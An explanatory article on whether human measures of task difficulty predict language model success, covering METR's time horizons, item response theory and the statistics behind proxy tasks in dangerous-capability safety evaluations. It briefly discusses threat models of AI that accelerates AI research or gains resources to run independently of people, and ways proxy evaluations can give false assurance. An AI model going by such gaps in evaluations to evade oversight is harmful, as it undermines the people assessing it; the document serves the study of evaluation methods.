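# Does human task difficulty predict language model success?

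## How human difficulty and model success are measured and compared

Researchers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some benchmarks also include data on how people did on the same tasks, so researchers can check whether models fail more often on tasks that people find harder.

Studies disagree widely on whether human task difficulty predicts model success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals and found that the logarithm of their time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no positive correlation between human measures of difficulty and difficulty for models on most of the datasets it examines. The disagreement comes partly from the tasks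 themselves and partly from how each study measured difficulty and which statistic it computed.

### The proxy inference

The question matters in safety testing. An evaluator may want to know whether a model could help someone break into the computers that run a power grid, and nobody can test that on a real grid. The evaluator therefore uses a proxy task, a test task that stands in for a real-world step that cannot or should not be tested directly. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver hunts for a string of characters hidden in a target system. If the model fails these, the evaluator would like to conclude that it would also fail at the real attack. Where the argument leans on human difficulty, it runs as follows:

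1. The model fails the proxy task, although the evaluators did what they could to get a success out of it.
2. People find the real step harder than the proxy task.
3. Tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models.
4. Therefore the model will fail the real step.

Evaluators can try to fix a model's failure with better prompts and extra training, and they can establish what people find hard by asking experts or running trials. The premise at issue is that tasks fall in the same order of difficulty for models as for people (the ordering premise).

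In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) consider a proxy valid only if a system that fails it cannot succeed at the more complex dangerous task. They think evaluators with enough domain knowledge could perhaps defend this claim for human misuse of a model. They see no clear way to defend it for a model acting on its own, because the model might take a route that needs no competence at the proxy. Their follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), adds the assumption that evaluators will see precursor abilities before dangerous ones appear. This also assumes an order of difficulty, but across successive models.

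Not every proxy needs the ordering premise. Goemans and colleagues accept a proxy if it resembles a necessary part of the attack or predicts success at such parts. If the proxy task is itself a necessary step in the real attack, a system that fails the proxy will also fail the attack, regardless of how hard either is for humans. But many proxies are only easier tasks of a similar kind, and inferring failure at the attack from failure at those proxies depends entirely on the ordering premise. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a "margin of safety", the gap in difficulty between the hardest task a system can do and the harmful one. This margin is reassuring only if the difficulty scale used to measure it also holds for the system.

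METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take people that long. METR projected a worst-case time horizon of about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. Its report covers two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that gets and keeps the resources to run independently of people. METR judged the risk from both to be low because it thought that even a 20-hour time horizon fell short of what either would need. It added that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some agents that solved hour-long coding problems also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. These errors support treating benchmark results as an upper bound on how well agents do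 in real settings. They also show that agents can fail at tasks that are easier for people than the ones they solve, so an evaluator who used the vending machine task as a proxy would have wrongly ruled out coding skills that the agents had.

In the other case, the AI developer Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's own entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating research in any field was therefore very low. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for the other fields. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the conclusion, largely on outside evidence, and thinks the proxy claim is probably right, but asks for an explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as cybersecurity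 or weapons-related biology.

### Three measures of human difficulty

Solve time is how long a person with the relevant skill takes to complete a task successfully. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on a logarithmic scale that keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. On their longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so the average leaves out nearly half of them. If only one expert in five can finish a task, and that expert takes an hour, the task gets the same solve time as one that every expert finishes in an hour. Solve time also doesn't distinguish long tasks from hard ones. Copying out a list of ten thousand names, for example, takes days but isn't difficult. Solve time also depends heavily on who does the task. On a set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained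 the code, and the models' performance fitted the contractors' times better.

Solve rate is the share of people who get a task right. It counts the failures that solve time leaves out, but it depends on who was tested. *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2026) took its addition problems from children in grade 3 and its division problems from children in grade 7, so a solve rate of 70% means something different in each set. Solve rates also bunch together for very easy and very hard questions. If everybody answers two questions correctly, both score 100%, even if one takes ten times as long, and on a multiple-choice test lucky guesses raise the rate for the hardest questions.

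A difficulty rating is a person's judgement of how hard a task is or how long it would take, made without a measured attempt. Ratings are easy to collect and exist for tasks that nobody has tried, but they aren't checked against performance. In the research that Kolesnikova and colleagues review, correlations between experts' judgements and measured difficulty range from about zero to 0.9. Raters can also rank tasks well but misjudge how hard each one is. In one study from 1952, the judges' pooled ranking of the questions was close to the true one, but the percentages of correct answers they predicted were significantly off. Kwa and colleagues found a related problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software, where annotators' time estimates were too short, particularly for the easiest tasks.

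### Success rate and item response theory

The basic measure of model success is the success rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task or set of tasks that succeed. Kwa and colleagues ran each model only about eight times per task. A model with a true success rate of 31% has about a one in twenty chance of failing all eight attempts, so eight failures on a proxy task don't rule out considerable ability. Even a low success rate may be enough for harm when failed attempts have no consequences. At 12% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success.

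Raw success rates mix up the task and the test taker. A score of 60% on hard questions may show more ability than 80% on easy ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates the two by estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test taker from a table of who got what right. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer is

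P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Under the formula, a test taker with ability 1 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 0, 50% on a task of difficulty 1, and 12% on a task of difficulty 3. The chance depends only on ability minus difficulty, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. This difference equals the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table of right and wrong answers most probable.

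In the Rasch model, every test taker faces the tasks in the same order of difficulty. Adding a second parameter, discrimination, allows that order to change with ability. Discrimination multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, so it sets how sharply a task separates weak test takers from strong ones. Suppose task A has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and task B has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A test taker of ability 0 succeeds on A 50% of the time and on B 12% of the time. At ability 3, the rates are 82% for A and 98% for B, so B is easier. Which of two tasks is harder could therefore differ between people and models, even if they differed only in ability. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds two more parameters when fitting language models, a floor for success by guessing and a ceiling for questions that even very able models do not always get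 right.

Researchers can fit such a model to answers from people or from AI models. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares children with AI models that process both images and text, estimates each item's Rasch difficulty from the children's answers and correlates it with the share of runs in which a model answers correctly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* estimates a model-based difficulty from language models' answers alone. These estimates predicted the performance of models not used in the estimation, but most human measures of difficulty correlated with them weakly or not at all. Difficulty was far more consistent among language models than between language models and people.

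Kwa and colleagues use the same S-shaped curve but replace its difficulty term with the logarithm of human solve time, so each task's position on the difficulty scale depends on how long people took to solve it rather than on how models performed.

### Correlation, R-squared and slope

The usual correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely points follow a straight line. If models do worse on the tasks people find harder, the correlation between human difficulty and model success is negative. *LEVANTE-bench* reverses the difficulty scale, so a higher r means closer agreement between people and models. Squaring r gives R-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.25.

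A rank correlation uses only the order of the values. Spearman's correlates the values' ranks. Kendall's takes the share of task pairs that the two rankings order the same way and subtracts the share they order differently. If a model scores 100%, 99%, 98% and 10% on four tasks at equal steps of increasing human difficulty, the rank correlation has magnitude 1 because the order is perfect, but R-squared is 0.62 because the points do not lie on a line. Rank correlation is more relevant than R-squared to the ordering premise.

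The slope measures how much the log-odds of success fall as solve time rises. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those on which it succeeds half the time. The log-odds are 1.39 at 80% and zero at 50%, so they fall by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 per doubling of solve time. This slope describes the average task of a given length and does not measure how far individual tasks scatter around that average. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with equal human times vary widely in difficulty for models.

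### How the same tasks can give different correlations

Averaging is the easiest way to raise a correlation. Here is an invented model on nine tasks:

| Solve time | Success rates on three tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100%, 60%, 20% | 60% |
| 1 hour | 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 80%, 40%, 0% | 40% |

Across the nine tasks, the correlation between the model's success and the logarithm of solve time has a magnitude of 0.24, and R-squared is 0.06. Sorting the tasks into three bins by length and correlating the bin averages raises both to 1 but leaves the slope at about 0.2 per doubling of solve time. The model still does better on the longer task in a third of the pairs with different solve times. A second invented model that scored 51% on every short task, 50% on every medium one and 49% on every long one would have an R-squared of 1 without binning, but a slope one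 tenth as steep.

Averaging over models has a similar effect, because the quirks of individual models partly cancel out. Kwa and colleagues' figure of about 80% is for success averaged over all the models they tested, whereas a safety evaluator has to assess a single model.

A narrow range of difficulty lowers the correlation. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one minute to 17 hours and the correlation is 0.8, keeping only the tasks above half an hour halves the spread and, with the same slope and scatter, lowers the correlation to about 0.55. Keeping only those above three hours lowers it to about 0.32. The tasks of Kwa and colleagues run from one second to 30 hours, a range of more than 16 doublings, which accounts for some of their high correlation. Most of the arithmetic problems in Kolesnikova and colleagues' collection, by contrast, were easy for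 the children, so the researchers divided the problems into four bands of difficulty and sampled by band to make sure they included harder ones.

Noise in the human measurements lowers a correlation too. If errors in the human measure are unrelated to the models, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the correlation between the measure and real human difficulty. In the 1952 study, single judges' predictions correlated with real difficulty at 0.40 to 0.85, and the judges' averages at 0.80 to 0.87. A true correlation of 0.8 between people and models would appear as 0.32 with the worst single judge and as about 0.64 to 0.70 with the averages. A researcher who wants to know how alike people and models are should correct for this noise. An evaluator who has only one expert's opinion of the real step should use the uncorrected correlation, because it describes the evidence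 available.

### What a correlation says about two tasks

The proxy inference compares two tasks, so it helps to convert r into the probability that human difficulty and model-based difficulty put two randomly drawn tasks in the same order. If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution across tasks with correlation r, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The formula holds because the differences between the two tasks on each measure also have correlation r, and the orders agree when both differences have the same sign.

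The evaluator usually also knows that the real step is much harder for people. If the gap in human difficulty is g standard deviations, the gap for models has mean r × g and variance 2(1 − r²). The chance that the order is the same for models is then Φ(r × g / √(2(1 − r²))), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| r | R-squared | Chance of the same order, random pair | Chance of the same order, two standard deviations apart |
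|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 75% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 86% | over 99% |

Guessing which of two tasks is harder for a model would be right 50% of the time. A gap of two standard deviations in human difficulty is large. On the benchmark that runs from one minute to 17 hours, it is a factor of about 55 in solve time, such as between a ten-minute task and a nine-hour one. If r is 0.9, the nine-hour task is almost certainly harder for the model too. If r is 0.3, there is a one in three chance that it is easier for the model. Reducing that chance to one in ten would require a gap of nearly six standard deviations, which is wider than the range of almost any benchmark.

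*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how far AI helps people do harm, warns that results on proxy tasks do not always predict real outcomes. As an example threshold, it suggests that proxies should predict performance on similar tasks with an R-squared above 0.25 on new data before anyone extends the findings to dissimilar tasks. If this R-squared behaves like a squared correlation, the threshold is in the second row of the table.

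The formula uses a normal distribution for convenience, but real difficulties may have longer tails or cluster by subject. It also ignores selection bias. The argument uses the proxy because the model failed it, and a failed task is more likely than others of the same human difficulty to be unusually hard for models. The chance that the real step is even harder for the model is therefore lower than the table shows. Goemans and colleagues describe a commercial version of this problem, in which evaluators under pressure to release a model may have reasons to choose tasks it does badly on.

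## Software tasks timed with human experts

The strongest evidence that human solve time predicts model success comes from software tasks. Kwa and colleagues wanted to track AI progress from GPT-2, released in 2019, to o3, released in 2025. Most benchmarks are far too hard for GPT-2 or trivial for o3. To compare both models on one scale, they measured each task's difficulty by the time a skilled person takes to complete it.

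### The tasks and the testers

The study combines three sets of tasks, about 170 in all.

| Task set | Tasks | Solve times | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
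| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run as fast as possible |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks for this study because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute and the earliest models could do none of them. A program scores every task. For tasks with continuous scores, METR set a pass mark that represents human performance.

METR intends each task to be a single coherent piece of work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. This rule excludes most tasks that are long only because they repeat an easy step.

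The testers on HCAST and RE-Bench were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the models while METR recorded their screens. On HCAST they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other testers' times. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks, in a web app that could time answers as short as one or two seconds. Altogether the testers made just over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

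For 21 HCAST tasks, more than a fifth of the set, the researchers had no successful attempts to average, so they estimated the solve time from informal test runs and similar tasks. RE-Bench testers had eight hours to get the best score they could, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. All seven RE-Bench tasks are therefore assigned a solve time of eight hours.

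### How closely success follows solve time

The R-squared of about 0.8 relates the logarithm of each task's solve time to its success rate averaged over all the models, without binning tasks by length. This corresponds to a correlation of about −0.89. If difficulties follow a normal distribution, ranking two randomly drawn tasks by solve time would put them in the right order about 85% of the time.

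Averaging success across models matters, though, because the models span six years and the early ones fail nearly every task that takes a person more than a minute. A task's average success therefore largely reflects when models became able to do it, which is a steadier measure than any one model's success.

Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between two models' success rates. Kwa and colleagues checked how much of this correlation comes from human solve time. For each model and task, they compared the actual success rate with the rate predicted from solve time, then measured how strongly these differences correlated from one model to another. The average correlation was 0.38, down from 0.71 for the raw success rates in this calculation. If solve time captured everything that makes a task hard for models, the correlation would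 be close to zero, so models share difficulties that solve time doesn't capture.

For a single model, the study fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human solve time, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, measured per doubling of solve time if the logarithms are to base 2. For a model with a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, a 15-minute task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the predicted success rate is 86%. The predicted rate is 50% at two hours and falls slowly after that, to 35% at four hours and 23% at eight hours, which is four times the model's time horizon.

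A predicted success rate of 50% could mean that the model succeeds on half its attempts at every two-hour task, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. METR reports that GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. An evaluator who picked a proxy from the tasks it always failed would have been wrong about a large share of the other tasks of the same length.

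### How much of the link survives within one task set

Kwa and colleagues point out a jump in success between the SWAA tasks and the HCAST tasks. Their success rates by task set show how large it is:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 99% | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |

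The two sets differ in format as well as length. A SWAA task is a single question, often multiple-choice. An HCAST task requires the model to operate a computer over many steps, so a model that cannot use the tools fails whether the task takes a person two minutes or ten hours. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fall from 95% to 1% probably has more to do with this difference than with task length. Pooling the sets would produce a strong correlation between length and success even if length made no difference within either set.

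The study gives one R-squared for all three sets together, but the success rates allow a rough estimate for HCAST alone. Averaged over the 13 models with SWAA scores, success is about 92% on SWAA, 29% on HCAST and 2% on RE-Bench. If individual HCAST tasks vary around their average with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points, which is a guess, then knowing only which set a task came from would give an R-squared of 0.65 to 0.75. To bring the total up to 0.8, solve time would need an R-squared of only about 0.3 to 0.45 within HCAST, or a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.65. With a correlation of 0.6, solve time would put two random HCAST tasks in the right order about 70% of the time. The correlation within HCAST is more relevant to the proxy inference than the total, because nobody would use a three-second multiple-choice question as a proxy for a cyberattack.

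The relation also varies with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for models as human solve time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. This may be partly because of how people spend that time. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the testers often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

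### Messy tasks

Real work is often vague, and it can be hard to tell whether it is going well. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features of this kind, such as an environment that changes while the solver is working, mistakes that cannot be undone, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. They had two contractors and a researcher mark which features each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has.

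On HCAST, models did worse on messy tasks than human solve time alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness explained a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the solver to guess a hidden mathematical function and gave it reason to test few guesses.

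Messy tasks also tend to be longer, so some of solve time's predictive power comes from messiness. The researchers chose features that they expected to trouble current models, which makes the effect of messiness look larger than it would with a neutral list. Messiness did not slow progress on tasks under an hour, where models' success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner tasks.

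The average messiness score was only 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. These data don't show how much harder such a messy task is for a model than its length implies, but the direction of the effect supports using human difficulty as a proxy for model difficulty. A real attack is usually messier than a capture-the-flag exercise, so if it also takes people longer, both its messiness and its length should make it harder for a model.

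In one experiment, however, making a task messier slowed people down but made it easier for a model. The task was to find a fact in a folder of research documents. METR scrambled the file and folder names and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. The testers' time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, o1's success rate should have dropped from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. This is one task and roughly a hundred runs, so chance may account for part of the rise, but the human times alone would not have predicted this change in how o1 searched.

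### Whose time to measure

The HCAST testers came to each task cold. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, split one of them in two, and recorded how long the repository's maintainers had needed to fix them. They then gave issues to outside contractors and to three models. Maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, as they would when reviewing a colleague's code. Four of the tasks have times from both groups:

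| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 0 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Fix a crash caused by a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contractors lost time on tools they didn't know, such as the program that managed the data pipeline. The models could use the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase.

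o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the maintainers' times predict an average success rate of around 80% on these four tasks, and the contractors' times predict about 33%. o1's average score was 43%, so the contractors' times come much closer. But they only get the average right. The contractors' times differ by less than one doubling, which should change success by about ten percentage points, and o1 did well on two tasks and failed the other two completely. There is also just one contractor attempt per task, and the one at the weighting problem scored only 0.25.

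METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. The choice of people to time also matters for safety arguments. If a task takes outsiders 5 to 18 times as long as insiders, using outsiders' time places it two to four doublings further along the scale. A model with a 50% chance of success based on outsiders' time would have an 80 to 92% chance on the same curve based on insiders' time. If an evaluator times contractors on the proxy tasks but asks a veteran of the power industry how long the real attack would take, the attack could look much closer to the proxies than it is. Asking a veteran about the proxies and an outsider about the attack would make the attack look further from the proxies than it is, creating a false sense of safety.

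### Errors in the human times

Critics of the study have focused on the human data. One problem is that the average solve times leave out failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues excluded these because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to models, such as testers lacking the right expertise, getting bored, or making a quick guess and moving on, which the payment scheme encouraged. The researchers accept that excluding failures makes solve times too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. However, testers also lacked context, which made their times longer, and METR thinks its estimates are probably too long for an expert doing such work in an ordinary job.

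Fitting the same curve to the human testers gives them a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* assumes that the testers' failures reflect their ability and estimates the task length up to which a model is more reliable than they are. This length doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If the payment scheme caused many of the failures, as METR believes, the comparison overstates how well the models do relative to humans.

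*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* argues that measured times bunch the longest tasks together. Only finished attempts can count, so a task that takes people anywhere from one to 100 hours would get about the same measured time as one that takes them from one to ten. Estimated times can be worse, because they can put tasks in the wrong order, and the proxy inference relies on that order. The contributor had written an easy and a hard version of one task, and METR's data list the easy one at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

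METR mostly answers that its main result, the growth of time horizons, holds despite such errors. The results changed little when Kwa and colleagues added random noise to the solve times, used only times from the testers they trusted most, or replaced each task's average human time with the fastest or slowest. METR also cites similar growth in other domains. In the comments under the article *Against the METR graph*, Transformer's critic replies that this is weak support, because many of the human times there are annotators' guesses and AI companies train their models heavily for all of those benchmarks.

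The fitted curve has also drawn criticism. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's horizons describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and the hard ones lower a model's overall success rate more than the easy ones raise it. On this analysis, METR overstates the lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time by roughly a factor of ten. When METR (2026) tried other curve shapes, 80% horizons instead rose by up to 100%, while 50% horizons fell by up to 35%. It traced the difference to very easy tasks, where a few unexpected failures flatten the whole of the original curve. Because that curve has a single slope, a model that gets better at long tasks can appear to get worse at short ones, as METR (2026) concedes.

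The critic's correction allows for variation between tasks, while the one in METR's note changes the shape of the curve. The critic's correction is more important when judging a particular task, because that task may not be typical for its length.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons to include uncertainty in the human solve times. METR treats each solve time as exactly known, even if it is based on one or two attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because tasks that many people fail then count as longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every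 variation.

These checks concern time horizons, and timing errors affect the correlation differently. If every solve time were too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon would be too, but the ranking of the tasks and the R-squared would not change. Absolute predictions would be less reliable, because at a slope of 0.6 an error of this size turns a 50% chance of success into 33% or 67%. Only errors that differ from task to task can change the ranking, and the modest widening of the intervals suggests that these matter less than which tasks happen to be in the set. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. This has not been tested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to find out.

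### Longer tasks in 2026

By 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Combining the new results with the old results for the earliest models gave the same doubling time as before, 196 days.

The larger suite also soon became inadequate for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains why the interval is so wide. The suite has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guesses. It was also close to saturation, where models succeed so often that a benchmark no longer separates stronger models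 from weaker ones. A few tasks could change the estimate. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, mainly because the model had done well on RE-Bench. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

METR's next update came in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, some abilities are still improving exponentially, and some of the added tasks are "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite.

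An estimate of this kind is a difficulty rating, even though it is given in hours. The scale therefore uses measured solve times for short tasks and relies increasingly on judgement for longer ones, where mistakes like the reversed 18-hour and 10-hour tasks are most likely. A long time horizon doesn't by itself show that ranking tasks by human time still predicts model success on long tasks, because the fitting procedure produces a horizon however widely the tasks scatter around the curve. The range from 8 to 64 hours also covers only three doublings, so the correlation among long tasks would be much weaker than the original 0.89 even if the slope had not changed.

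METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that depend on judgement to remain hard to establish.

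Scoring a philosophical argument surely takes a person much less time than the 12-hour software tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 was already expected to succeed half the time. Human solve time therefore seems to put these two kinds of task in the wrong order of difficulty for models, plausibly because of how models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A model can therefore become very good at long tasks with checkable answers while remaining mediocre at short tasks that require judgement.

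Companies' own data raise the same doubt about everyday work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do less well on real tasks from OpenAI employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Lengths extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolated lengths were converted from models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, not measured directly by METR, so part of the gap may be conversion error. Another part may come from differences in how the companies decide how long a task is. But even a gap a quarter of that size would be three doublings of task length, enough at a slope of 0.6 to lower the chance of success from 86% to 50%.

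## Item response theory applied to the timed software tasks

METR's time horizon calculation uses the logarithm of human solve time as each task's difficulty, so it cannot show whether solve time is a good measure of difficulty for models. Item response theory estimates difficulty from which models solve which tasks, so researchers can check how well human solve time predicts those estimates.

Kwa and colleagues explain why they didn't use item response theory. In that approach, a task's estimated difficulty depends on which models took the test, so adding a new model can change the scores of the old ones. Setting difficulties in advance from human solve times makes each model's time horizon depend only on its own results. It also leaves fewer parameters to estimate, with one slope per model instead of one per task.

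### The shape of the success curve

The simpler method assumes that a model's success rate falls along a particular S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. In March 2026, METR compared this curve with about a dozen alternatives. For each model, it left out one family of similar tasks, fitted a curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. The same S-shaped curve, with one slope shared by all models, predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. A shared slope also keeps the models' curves from crossing, so a more able model has a higher predicted success rate at every task length, rather than only on short tasks or only on long ones.

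The original curve is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Removing the failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Errors in the human times flatten the curve too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. To correct for this, it added noise to the times, recorded how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. The corrected time horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 7 hours 40 minutes with separate slopes and 7 hours 50 minutes with a shared one, so the choice of slope hardly matters after the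 correction. The correction is rough, because adding a realistic amount of noise sometimes left the time horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

### Estimating difficulty from the results

All of these curves treat solve time as the difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian instead estimate each task's difficulty and allow almost any increasing relationship between it and solve time. They use 228 METR tasks in 79 families and the results of 26 models, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. For 29% of the tasks, the solve time is an expert's estimate.

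Their statistical model has two parts:

log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

difficulty = f(log₂ of solve time) + family effect + task effect

The first line is a Rasch model with a common slope β. In the second, all 26 models share a smooth curve f, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never falls. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one for each model, and these did no better than the straight line.

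The family effect is how much harder or easier a group of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, is than their solve times suggest. The task effect is the remaining difference for a single task. Both effects average zero, and their typical size can change with solve time. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the difficulties from the current curve and refitting the curve to the new difficulties.

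The statistical model also has to account for repeated runs that agree more often than expected. If solve time gave the right success rate for every model on every task, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Part of the gap arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which the task effect captures. But ability and difficulty don't fully determine how a model does on a given task. Nguyen and Fithian therefore let each pairing of model and task have its own success rate, which varies around the rate that ability and difficulty predict.

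Repeated runs of the same task carry less weight when their results are correlated. If the correlation between runs is ρ, then n runs carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 0.5, eight runs would count as fewer than two. Eight failures on a proxy task are good evidence that the model can't do that task, but much weaker evidence about other tasks of the same difficulty.

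To test their model, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their model's predictions beat those of the straight line with a shared slope on all 12 scoring measures. So did the predictions of a simpler version with the flexible curve but no family or task effects, which suggests that the shape of the curve is responsible for much of the gain. Most of the improvement was for language models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest language models, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same predictions.

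### Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes

Solve time predicts difficulty well across the range as a whole. The fitted curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. The average 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than the average 3-minute one.

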